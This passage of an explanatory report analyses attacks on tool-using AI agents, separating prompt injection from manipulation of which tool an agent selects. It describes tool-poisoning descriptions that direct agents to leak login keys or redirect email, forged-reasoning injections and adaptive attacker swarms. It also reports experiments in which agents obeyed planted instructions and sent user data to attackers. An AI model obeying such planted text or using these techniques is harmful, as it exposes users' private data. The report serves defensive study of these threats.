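# Poisoned inputs and poisoned selection in threat models for tool-using AI

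## How a tool-using agent finds, chooses and reads its tools

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling external tools over several steps. A tool can be almost any program that accepts requests in a fixed form, such as a weather service, a search engine, a payment system or a company's customer database. The model alone produces only text, so an agent books a flight or sends an email through software that other people wrote and, often, published for anyone's agent to use. This exposes the agent's user to two kinds of attack. An attacker may plant text that the agent obeys (prompt injection is the main form), or may get the agent to choose the attacker's own tool, page or product for a task the user did request. Both depend on how the agent learns about its tools.

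The model requests tools but never runs them itself. In the cycle that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the developer's application sends the model the user's message and the definitions of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The application runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then either requests another tool or gives its answer. The model receives a description of the tool that someone wrote beforehand and the tool's output, but never its code.

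### Tool documents, catalogues and skills

An agent knows a tool by its *tool document*, which consists of a name, a description and a list of parameters. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weather service named "WeatherAPI", with a one-line description saying that it returns the current weather for a city, and the city as its only parameter. They stress that an agent chooses tools almost entirely on the basis of this text, and that the text is unverified. Publishers therefore have an incentive to polish it. In *Optimize Metadata*, OpenAI tells developers that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex use the metadata they supply to decide when to call a tool. It advises them to treat that metadata "like product copy", test it with prompts, log revisions and review usage figures weekly.

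A common format for tool documents comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. A publisher runs an MCP server that offers one or more tools. The agent's application, acting as the client, requests a list of the tools and later sends calls to the server. MCP is now very widely used, and in July 2026 the project's own blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

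The Model Context Protocol specification also allows annotations, which are optional notes on how a tool behaves (for instance, that it only reads data), and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It includes no such warning about a tool's name and description, and a client could hardly withhold these from the model, which uses them to choose a tool. A name also doesn't identify the tool's publisher, because names only have to be unique within one server, so two publishers can each offer a tool named "search".

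A *catalogue* is the collection of options an agent chooses from. Some catalogues belong to a platform. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts over 950 MCP servers in the directory for the company's model, Claude. Others accept entries from almost anyone, such as the official MCP Registry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) launched as an open catalogue of publicly available servers. A company can also give its agent a private list of a dozen tools, and much of what follows about retrieval does not apply to such a list.

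Catalogues hold *skills* as well as tools. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular kind of task. Its main file, SKILL.md, opens with a name and a description. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at the start, and reads the rest only if it judges the skill relevant. The agent is supposed to follow the instructions it reads there, so Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others first. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) lists four registries that each offered between 36,000 and 288,000 skills in May 2026. *SkillsBench* (2026) counts about 2.0 million across GitHub, marketplaces and partner inventories, but it removed duplicates only within each source, so a skill listed in two sources counts twice.

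### One request in four steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable flight to Lisbon on Friday. The agent draws on a large catalogue that includes five flight-booking tools. All five can do the job equally well, but one belongs to an attacker who wants travellers' passport details. The attacker's tool may well book real flights.

The agent first has to find the flight tools. A large catalogue can take up too much of a model's context, the text it can process at one time. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that the definitions for a typical set of five business services can use about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before any work starts, and that Claude picks the right tool less reliably when it has more than 30 to 50 available. A separate component, the *retriever*, therefore scores the entries against the request and passes the best few to the model.

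In the research literature, the retriever usually works with *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions, and places texts with similar meanings close together. OpenAI's guide to its retrieval service gives the example question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% on similarity of meaning, while a remark about a delicious moon cake has a word overlap of 40% and scores 28%.

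Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, set this out formally. Let T be the catalogue, q the request, m_t the document of tool t, and φ the embedding model. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

s(q,t) = φ(q)·φ(m_t) / (‖φ(q)‖ ‖φ(m_t)‖)

The score equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The retrieved set R_k(q;T) contains the k tools in T with the highest scores, the *top-k*. The request q may be the user's own words or a sub-goal that arises during the task. With k = 5, the Lisbon request should return the five flight tools, unless a hotel or car-hire tool has a document closer to the request's wording. The only thing about a tool that affects its score is its document, so a service that has never worked scores as well as a good one with the same description.

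Commercial systems differ from this picture. Anthropic's built-in tool search matches patterns or keywords in names, descriptions and parameter text. It covers up to 10,000 tools and returns five by default. Developers who want to use embeddings have to add them. In OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model starts with the names and descriptions of functions or groups of functions, then loads the full definitions of those it needs. The notation fits any system that ranks entries and keeps only the top ones. But an attack tuned to embeddings may fail against keyword search, and when the model itself decides what to load, finding a tool partly overlaps with choosing it.

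The model then picks one tool from the retrieved set. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical prompt for this step, which consists of an opening instruction, the user's task, the names and descriptions of the k tools, and a closing instruction to name exactly one. In the notation above, E(q,R_k) is the tool that the model E selects for request q. Jawad and Brunel also allow the model to pick no tool and answer in words.

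A tool's *selection rate* is the share of requests for which the agent picks it. If the model had no preference among the five flight tools, each would have a selection rate of 20%. Sneh and colleagues tested ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, with five real services and 100 user requests for each, and measured average selection rates between 18.9% and 20.2% across six models. The average would be close to 20% even if a model strongly preferred one tool, because the five rates add up to 100%, apart from failed calls and noise. Sneh and colleagues do report that models have strong initial preferences for particular tools, so the attacker's flight tool might start far above 20% or close to zero. Even at 20%, it would receive one traveller in five without any manipulation, so the success of an attack on the choice has to be judged against the tool's starting rate.

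After choosing a tool, the model fills in the *arguments*, the values for the tool's parameters. For the flight, these include the date, the destination, the traveller's name and probably a passport number, which honest booking services also ask for. These arguments carry the user's data to the tool. To prevent leaks, the MCP specification recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before the call, but a passport number would look normal in a flight booking.

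Finally, the application calls the tool and adds its output to the conversation for the model to read. The output may be a booking reference, a table of fares or an error message. The tool's operator controls all of this text, and the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether a fare described as refundable really is. If the task is unfinished, the steps repeat with a new q, for example to enter the flight in the user's calendar. The earlier output normally stays in the context during these later steps.

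### Web pages and stored documents

Agents gather evidence in much the same way. Before booking, the agent might search the web for an airline's refund rules or consult the travel policy of the user's employer. For stored documents, OpenAI's retrieval service cuts each file into chunks, embeds them, scores them against the query and returns at most ten by default. If T stands for a collection of passages instead of tools, R_k(q;T) is the evidence the model reads. With Anthropic's web search, the model may search several times, reading the results before deciding whether to search again. Public search engines rank pages by more than similarity of meaning (links between pages also count), but the model still sees a short ranked list.

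There are no arguments to fill in here, and E(q,R_k) stands for the passage the model relies on or the product it recommends. The timing also differs, because a passage on the list can enter the context before the model has chosen anything, whereas a tool's output reaches the model only if the agent calls the tool.

### What an attacker can touch

In the flight example, the attacker's influence begins when they publish a tool. A new entry in T can change R_k(q;T) for users who have never heard of its publisher, and many new entries can change it substantially. The wording of the tool document affects both the retriever's score and the model's choice. The publisher can also use the parameter list to ask for personal details that the booking does not need. After the model chooses the tool, the tool's output enters the conversation. All of this text can change after the user installs the tool.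 Shi and colleagues point to studies in which a malicious MCP server changes its tool description after the agent has approved it. People who publish no tools can also get text in front of the model, because the agent reads web pages, reviews and emails written by strangers.

Which of these openings matter depends on the attacker. A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Studies of tool choice differ considerably in their assumptions on all three points, even when every attacker in them is someone with a tool to publish.

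| Study | Goal | Knowledge | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | The agent picks the attacker's tool for one target task, however users phrase it | Knows the task, but cannot see the other tools, k, the retriever or the model | Publishes a tool, writes its name and description, and rehearses on home-made copies of the system |
| Sneh and colleagues | The agent prefers the attacker's tool to its competitors | Sees the whole tool database, usage statistics and a sample of user requests; may not know the model | Rewrites the tool's name and description, but not its parameter list |
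| Jawad and Brunel | Attacker's tools fill the entire retrieved set | Has a set of target requests, but no access to the retriever or to the other tools | Publishes up to hundreds of tools |

A success rate for the attacker in one row is weak evidence of how the attacker in another would perform. Some of the assumptions are also more plausible than others. Sneh and colleagues' attacker improves a description by trial and error, which requires feedback from the platform. Anthropic provides some of that feedback by giving publishers in its directory a dashboard of adoption, errors and usage by product. It is a much stronger assumption that a platform would also share a breakdown against competitors or a sample of what users typed. Shi and colleagues' attacker needs neither, but has to guess from a replica how the real system behaves.

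In the flight example, suppose the attacker wants the passport details of people who ask an agent to book a flight. The attacker knows roughly how such requests are worded and can look up the other four tools' documents, but cannot see inside the retriever or the model. The attacker can publish tools, write their documents and outputs, and put pages on the web, but cannot alter the user's request, the developer's instructions or anyone else's tool. The agent may choose the attacker's tool for the booking and pass it the passport number as an ordinary argument. It may also book through an honest tool, read text written by the attacker during the task, and send the number somewhere the user never asked it to go.

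## Two kinds of attack and how to tell them apart

A *poisoned input* is attacker-written content that makes an agent do something the user did not ask for when the agent reads it. In the flight example, this is the planted text that gets the agent to send the passport number to a stranger. The main form of poisoned input is prompt injection, in which the agent obeys text from an untrusted source as an instruction. *Poisoned selection* is an attacker's influence over which tool, document or product the agent picks for a task the user did ask for. The passport thief's own booking tool is an example.

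Neither label is established, and the terms for selection are especially unsettled. Sneh and colleagues use the term "tool-selection attacks". Other papers refer to preference manipulation, or to ranking manipulation when an AI search engine ranks pages or products.

### Means and ends

People arguing about whether an attack counts as prompt injection often confuse how the attacker influences the agent with what the attacker wants it to do. The attacker may write an order or a claim, or rely on a signal such as a high list ranking or a large number of downloads. The goal may be to make the agent take a new action, or only to make it pick the attacker's option. Any of these methods can serve either goal.

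| Means | End: a new action | End: being picked |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Text on a web page directs the agent to email the passport number to an outside address | A tool description directs the agent to use this tool for every flight |
| Claim | A tool's output falsely states that the airline needs a passport scan, sent to a certain address, to confirm the booking | A tool description falsely promises the lowest fares |
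| Position or popularity | Bought reviews make a needless "identity check" look like a normal part of booking, so the agent runs it | Bought reviews or a high place in the list make the thief's tool look like the obvious choice |

Poisoned input and poisoned selection differ in the attacker's goal, while prompt injection is defined by its method, so an attack can be both prompt injection and poisoned selection. The paper on ToolHijacker, an attack by Shi and colleagues, has "prompt injection" in its title, but the attack aims only to influence which tool is chosen. Instructions planted in web pages to raise a product in an AI-written ranking belong in the same cell of the table.

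One piece of text can also combine several methods. As a baseline for their own attack, Sneh and colleagues appended a fixed suffix to tool descriptions. It told the agent to call the function whenever possible, praised the function's quality, and said that a well-known company trusted it and many people used it. If an agent then picks the tool, we can't tell from that choice alone whether the order, the praise or the supposed popularity caused it.

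### Three tests

We can try the tests on two versions of the theft. In the first, the agent books through the thief's tool. In the second, it books through a legitimate tool but reads a planted page while looking up refund rules. The page contains an instruction to send the passport number to an outside address.

One can tell the two attacks apart by removing every instruction from the attacker's text and checking whether the attack still works. Without its instructions, the planted page is an ordinary page about refunds, and the theft fails. The thief's tool keeps its name, its promise of refundable fares and its parameter list, so the agent may well still choose it. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) built malicious tools of this second kind, using a language model to write names, descriptions and parameter lists that would be attractive to an agent. They report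 that the attack needs no prompt injection. It succeeded in 81% to 95% of trials in simulated workflows, where the main goal was to get the agent to call the malicious tool.

However, an attack can survive this test without being a selection attack. The table's false statement about a passport scan contains no order, yet an agent that believes it will do something the user never asked for. The test shows whether an attack depends on orders, and so whether a defence against orders could stop it.

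The next test leaves the text unchanged but has a fair process choose the tool, either a random draw among the tools that can do the job or a person who checks who runs each one. A draw gives the thief's tool one booking in five, however well its description reads, and a careful check may give it none. The planted page works as well as before, because in that attack the agent had already picked an honest tool, and it still reads and obeys the page's instruction.

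This test also shows that the location of the text is a poor guide to the kind of attack. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, describes "tool shadowing", in which one tool's description contains instructions that change how the agent selects or uses another, trusted tool. This can work without the agent ever calling the malicious tool, as long as both tools' definitions are in the model's context. For example, the thief's description could instruct the agent to copy passport details into a field of the honest booking tool that the thief can read. The theft would happen even if a fair process picked the honest tool every time, so this is a poisoned input even though it sits in a tool document.

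The remaining test is whether each action would have been proper with an honest tool. Passing a passport number to a flight-booking service is proper, so every step in the booking through the thief's tool passes, and only the recipient is wrong. Emailing the number to a stranger fails whichever tool the agent used. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request can therefore detect the planted-page attack but not the attack through the thief's tool.

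Some attacks are partly one kind and partly the other under this test. Mo and colleagues gave each simulated agent a made-up user profile with 11 personal fields, such as name, address and phone number, and a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that prohibited disclosing them. An agent that gives these fields to a malicious tool has chosen a bad tool and has also broken an instruction that applied to honest tools. Their leakage results therefore reflect more than selection. Leakage through a flight tool whose parameter list included the traveller's bank password would also reflect more than selection.

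The tests can also disagree about a whole attack. Suppose an agent selects a tool only because the tool's description orders it to. The attack fails if the order is removed, which suggests prompt injection. But a fair choice between tools would also remove the advantage, and every action the agent took would have been proper with an honest tool, which suggests poisoned selection. The attack uses an order to influence selection, so defences against either kind may work.

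### The chance of harm

The steps from the previous section give each attack its own chain of probabilities. For one request,

P(selection harm) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen | retrieved) × P(harm | chosen)

P(injection harm) = P(read) × P(obeyed | read) × P(harm | obeyed)

where the vertical bar means "given that". In the notation used earlier, P(retrieved) is the chance that the attacker's tool is in R_k(q;T), and P(chosen | retrieved) is the chance that E(q,R_k) is then that tool.

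Experiments often measure only one of these factors. Mo and colleagues define a tool's invocation probability as the share of test queries for which the agent selects it from a set containing that tool and the normal ones. Sneh and colleagues search for the name and description that maximise the model's probability of calling the attacker's tool, summed over user queries. In both cases the model always sees the attacker's tool, so P(retrieved) is 1 by construction. In a large catalogue, the retriever would sometimes leave the tool out, so the attack would succeed less often, other things being equal.

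Some invented figures show why the two chains need separate treatment. Suppose the retriever returns the thief's tool for 80% of flight requests, the agent picks it half the time when it is there, and every booking through it gives the thief the traveller's passport details. The risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 40%. Suppose the planted page initially carries the same risk, because the agent reads it on 80% of requests, obeys it half the time, and always gives up the details when it obeys. The developer then trains the model to resist orders in retrieved text, and obedience falls from 50% to 5%. The risk from the planted page drops to 0.8 × 0.05 × 1 = 4%. The risk from the thief's tool stays at 40%, provided that its description did not rely on orders.

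If a traveller faces both attacks, and they succeed or fail independently, a tenfold improvement against injection lowers the chance that at least one works from 64% to about 42%, a reduction of only about a third.

Manipulation accounts for 24 of the 40 percentage points. An agent that chose evenly among five retrieved tools would still send 16% of travellers to the thief (0.8 × 0.2 × 1). Those 16 points come from having a malicious tool in the catalogue, and making the model's choice more even-handed would not remove them.

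P(harm | chosen) can also be high without any further influence on the model. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message but silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The harm comes from the tool's code, so the model has no malicious instruction to follow or refuse.

Attacks also differ in how often they must succeed. Sneh and colleagues point out that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, succeeds once it has bypassed the defences, while a tool-selection attack has to bias the agent consistently across many different queries. Injection is often closer to the jailbreak, because an agent that obeys a single order can expose a user's whole inbox. A seller who wants market share gains little from one selection. The passport thief is in between, since each selection yields one passport.

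### A persuasive description is also an input

A tool description is text that the attacker wrote and the model read, so one could call every poisoned selection a poisoned input and drop the distinction. MITRE's definition of prompt injection is broad enough to allow this. It covers malicious prompts that cause a model "to act in unintended ways", which would include an agent booking through a thief.

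Both attacks can arrive as text, but they exploit different mistakes. An agent that emails a passport number because a web page contained an order has treated information as an instruction. A model that never did this would be safe from the planted page. An agent that believes a tool description promising refundable fares is using the description as information, as intended, so the same model would still pick the thief's tool if the promise were attractive enough. It needs a reason to doubt the promise, and obeying the right people perfectly does not give it one.

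Part of the selection also happens outside the language model. A retriever that compares embeddings does not follow instructions, so training the model to resist them has no effect on P(retrieved). There may also be no attacker-written text. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, notes that a ranker can build a one-sided context out of ordinary, relevant items, so a content filter has no malicious string to remove.

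The objection does have force for single sentences. "Suitable for every flight booking" is grammatically a claim, but an agent might respond to it much as it would to an order. Deleting the imperatives from a description will not show whether such a sentence works by persuasion or by obedience, because that depends on the model.

### Honest sellers and poisoned selection

Honest publishers also want agents to pick their tools, and OpenAI's advice to write metadata like product copy is meant for them. If poisoned selection meant any effort to get a tool picked, it would include ordinary marketing.

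*Strategic classification*, the study of decision rules that people adapt to, helps distinguish the two kinds of attack. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school used this number in admissions, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. The paper calls such behaviour *gaming* and defines it as strategic behaviour that is "not dishonest or against the rules" but brings an unintended advantage.

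They model it as a game in which a player called Jury moves first and publishes a rule f that labels every input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A player called Contestant, whose true features are x, may then present different features y at a cost c(x,y). Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2 to Contestant, who therefore makes the change whenever it wins acceptance and costs less than 2. If Δ(x) stands for what Contestant ends up presenting and h for the correct label, Jury's payoff is

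Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

The correct label depends on the original x, so buying books doesn't change whether the child is a good student. Jury does best by anticipating Contestant's response when choosing f, for instance by requiring more books than the unmanipulated data would justify.

Publishers can rewrite a tool's description in a catalogue with almost no effort. Suppose an agent judges tools by their descriptions alone and accepts at least one description. If every publisher can adopt that description, and acceptance is worth more to them than the effort of adopting it, the agent ends up accepting every tool. The description then carries no information about whether a fully informed user would accept the tool. This is a limiting case, because real agents pick one tool out of several and real publishers know the agent's rule only roughly. It still gives a reason to put little weight on anything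 a publisher can change with almost no effort.

Some signals are harder for an attacker to change than others, and Hardt and colleagues use this difference in an experiment on review spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can delete a malware link to look innocent, but the message then loses its purpose. The passport thief doesn't have to hide anything comparable, because although the thief's tool must request a passport number, honest competing tools request one too, so the request doesn't distinguish it from them.

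Hardt and colleagues say that keeping the rule secret is not a reliable defense either, because outsiders can often learn about a rule from its outcomes. Sneh and colleagues assume an attacker who does this by changing a description and watching the selection rate.

Later models also allow for real improvement. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) separates gaming, which changes the observed features but not the true label, from improvement, which can change both. A flight service improves if it starts selling refundable tickets and mentions them in its description, but it is gaming if it just pads the description with superlatives. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), those just short of the acceptance threshold choose manipulation over improvement because it takes less effort, even though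 it may fail and improvement is certain to work. If catalogues behave similarly, much of the gaming will come from publishers whose tools are nearly good enough, and most of these publishers won't be criminals.

Changing only the text can even help the user. If a service has always sold refundable tickets but described itself vaguely, saying so clearly improves the agent's choice. Gaming is too common, and often too harmless, to count as poisoning by itself. The better criterion is h. A selection is clearly poisoned when someone's influence leads the agent to an option that the user would have refused if they had known the facts. The thief's tool meets this condition even if its description is polite. Usman takes a similar view of evidence: an agent is supposed to update on relevant documents, and the security concern arises when the agent or its developer treats an untrusted or compromised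 selector as representative.

The attacker in Sneh and colleagues' threat model is a borderline case because it is a legitimate provider and the competing tools can all do the job, so a user may lose nothing when the agent picks one over another. They call the behaviour malicious because it disadvantages other providers. Their results are still relevant to worse attackers, because a thief could use the same wording and the agent would have nothing else to judge by.

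### OWASP, MITRE and NIST categories

Security teams mostly work from shared lists of risks. The software security non-profit OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*, prompt injection is again first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The lower entries include supply chain risks, misinformation, and vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern systems that retrieve documents. None of the ten headings refers to an agent's choice among tools.

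The order of the list is weak evidence of how often each attack happens. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that the ranking still relies mainly on a community vote, with a new check against 7,714 recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first despite relatively few recorded incidents. Incident records are probably an even worse guide to poisoned selection, because a booking made through the wrong tool looks like any other booking.

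In December 2025, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced OWASP's separate list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its first entry is agent goal hijack, and their example is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a channel for stealing data. The second, tool misuse, covers agents that use legitimate tools for harmful ends. The thief's flight tool fits better under agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as compromised components such as tools and prompts. Even that fit is loose, because the tool belonged to the thief from the start and nobody compromised it.

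MITRE's ATLAS has much finer categories. The table gives the nearest heading in each list for four versions of the flight attack. The matches are approximate because an entry may cover more than its heading suggests.

| Version of the attack | OWASP, language models | OWASP, agents | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order on a web page sends the passport number elsewhere | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection |
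| The thief's tool wins the booking through its description | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Tool poisoning, under "definition and instructions" |
| The thief writes a misleading page so that searches about refunds return it | Misinformation, or vector and embedding weaknesses | Memory and context poisoning | Retrieval content crafting |
| The thief's tool gains trust through downloads and a respectable account history | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Reputation inflation |

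Several ATLAS entries cover both kinds of attack. MITRE defines retrieval content crafting as writing content that user queries will retrieve and that will influence the user, and adds that an attacker can use it alone or with a prompt injection. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* also covers content that common queries often retrieve, which may contain false information, malicious instructions or both. Two incidents filed under the same technique may therefore need different defences.

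MITRE's entry for tool poisoning comes closest to poisoned selection, because it covers tool definitions that manipulate how an agent "interprets, selects, or invokes" a tool. But MITRE also requires that a poisoned tool's effects differ materially from its stated function. A flight tool that secretly keeps passport numbers meets that condition, but one that books flights exactly as described and is chosen for most requests because of flattering wording probably does not.

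OWASP maps its 2026 entries to ATLAS and to guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, whose publication AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning. These mappings help teams compare reports filed under different headings. They do not show whether an attack depended on the agent following an instruction, so an analyst still has to check each case.

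## Attacks that work through what the agent reads

When an agent looks up an airline's refund rules, the page's text enters the same conversation as the user's request, so whoever wrote the page has written part of the model's input. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named attacks that exploit this *indirect prompt injection*. Earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing a stranger's text becomes comparable to running a stranger's program.

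Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on their own test applications. If a user opened the assistant beside a web page, text on the page could steer the assistant even if the user could not see the text. Attackers could also send the text by email, trick users into pasting it, or use a short injection that directs the model to fetch a longer one. Greshake and colleagues warned that email assistants could spread an injection like a computer worm, because an assistant that reads an infected email can send the same text to other people.

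### How a sentence on a page becomes an action

A model's input is a single sequence of tokens. In the flight example, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier tool calls and the refund page, one after another. Special markers label each stretch with a *role*, such as user or tool output. Developers train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks these roles by authority. Under this hierarchy, the model may use tool output as information but must never follow instructions in it.

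Every part of the sequence can influence the model's next token despite the role markers, so the model has to infer which text carries authority. If the thief's sentence on the refund page is worded like a request from the user, the role marker and the wording indicate different authors. If the model goes by the wording, it requests a call to the email tool and fills in the passport number. The call looks like any other, and the application runs it.

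In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how often wording overrides role markers inside the model. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise roles. They used identical web text wrapped in five different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then labelled ordinary user messages as tool output. If the markers governed the model's internal representation, the probes should have classified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four open models, the probes gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user.

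Ye and colleagues also tested whether this confusion leads to harm. They gave an agent web pages to summarise that contained hidden commands to send out a secret file, and varied the text around the commands. Some versions stated that what followed came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the probes measured as least similar to user text, and 70% in the group they measured as most similar. A second attack imitated the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Adding this forged reasoning to a hidden command raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. Without it, the rate was 2% or less on all but one of the models tested. In a separate test on harmful chat requests, rewording the forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

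The rewording experiment is the best evidence that style causes the failure, because it changed the wording but not the argument. But the probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may represent roles differently.

A model can resist an injection in two ways. It can identify that the text came from a web page and ignore any command in it, however the attacker phrases it, or it can recognise a familiar kind of attack, such as a request for a password file. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly rely on the second method, which is weaker because a model that uses only that method will do well on known attacks but fail on new ones.

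### Orders in tool descriptions

A tool description is a good place for an attacker to hide instructions, because the model has to read it to use the tool and users seldom see all of it. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, gave the first public demonstration of this method and called it *tool poisoning*. The company connected Cursor, a coding agent, to a malicious server offering a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private login keys and pass them as an extra argument, and the agent followed them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full argument.

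In a second experiment, Cursor also had access to a trusted email tool from another server. The description of the number-adding tool contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address. The agent did so even when the user named a different recipient. A user who reviewed the log would have seen only calls to the trusted email tool, and would have had to check their arguments to notice the changed address.

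*MindGuard* (2025) states the attacker's goal formally. Let Q be the user's request, T_T the trusted tools, T_M the malicious ones, and F the model, which outputs a tool T_c and arguments A_c:

(T_c, A_c) = F(Q, T_T ∪ T_M), with T_c ∈ T_T

The condition on the right requires the agent to call an honest tool. If the request requires tool T_t with arguments A_t, the attacker can aim for a call to an unrelated tool (T_c ≠ T_t) or a call to the correct tool with altered arguments (T_c = T_t but A_c ≠ A_t). Invariant Labs' email attack, an instance of what MITRE calls tool shadowing, alters only the arguments.

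*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks by adding one poisoned tool at a time to the tools of 45 real MCP servers, then running 1,348 cases on 20 model configurations. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used a legitimate tool to do the harm. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered a tool call's arguments worked best, at 46.7%, perhaps because the agent's plan still matches the user's request and only one value is wrong. Every model refused in less than 3% of cases.

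Orders written for tool outputs did not work when Wang and colleagues moved them into tool descriptions. On one small model, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for orders written for descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because an output is the latest thing the model has read, while a description is one of many and needs to specify when the order applies and why. They did not test this explanation separately, but the result shows that a model's resistance to orders in one place is little evidence of its resistance in another.

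All of these models are now old. In July 2026, a newer study, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), tested 18 models in 12 *frameworks*, the software that connects a model to its tools. With the same 18 models, attacks using poisoned tools succeeded in 4.6% of valid trials in AG2 and 24.1% in LlamaIndex. The framework can therefore change the risk about fivefold, so a success rate reported for a model alone is incomplete.

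Microsoft reported in 2026 that attackers were using these techniques against a growing range of company agents. It gives the example of a finance team whose agent checks suppliers' bank details with an outside tool. The team approves the tool, and a later update adds a hidden instruction to its description. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends the tool a summary of them. The tool returns a plausible answer, so the analyst notices nothing. The agent would have called the attacker's tool anyway, and the harm comes from the added instruction.

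### How well models resist in late 2026

Developers now train models against injection, and the older test attacks have largely stopped working. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks, which the tester writes in advance and never changes, were already failing against new frontier models by mid-2025. Attacks from a public contest between human experts now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

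Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built an attacker that learns from its failures. It consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent proposes a text, tries it on the target model, sees how close it came, and revises it. The agents share notes and a ranking of the best attempts. The *query budget*, which is the number of tries the attacker gets against the target, was 20 per agent, or 320 in total, for each scenario. The attack succeeded if any one of these tries worked.

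In each of 100 scenarios, the target model was partway through a task such as booking a tutor, and the attacker could insert text into the last tool result. The attacker tried to make the model call a specific, unrelated tool with the right arguments, for instance to log blood pressure readings. Most of these goals were deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to leak a password because it recognises the danger, even if it has mistaken the inserted text for an instruction. A harmless goal removes that reason to refuse, so the test comes closer to measuring whether the model considers where an instruction came from.

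The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

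Testing with fixed attacks understates the risk. Suppose that every try against Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance p of success. The model resisted 150 tries 87% of the time, so (1 − p)^150 = 0.87 and p is about 0.09%. A tester who tried one fixed text in each of the 100 scenarios would then have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model was safe. At the same p, the model would resist all 320 tries in 74% of scenarios. It actually did so in 66%. The attackers may have improved as they went, although with only 100 scenarios, chance could account for much of the gap.

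The quality of the attacker matters as well as its persistence. When weaker models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 queries in about 97% to 100% of scenarios. A robustness score therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and it can get worse after release even if the model doesn't change.

These figures do not directly measure the risk to users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters and other protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models. Their attacker also tuned each text to one exact conversation, whereas the thief's refund page has to work on many travellers whose requests the thief has never seen. But a thief with access to the same model can test texts in private and publish only the one that worked.

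### Injections on live web pages

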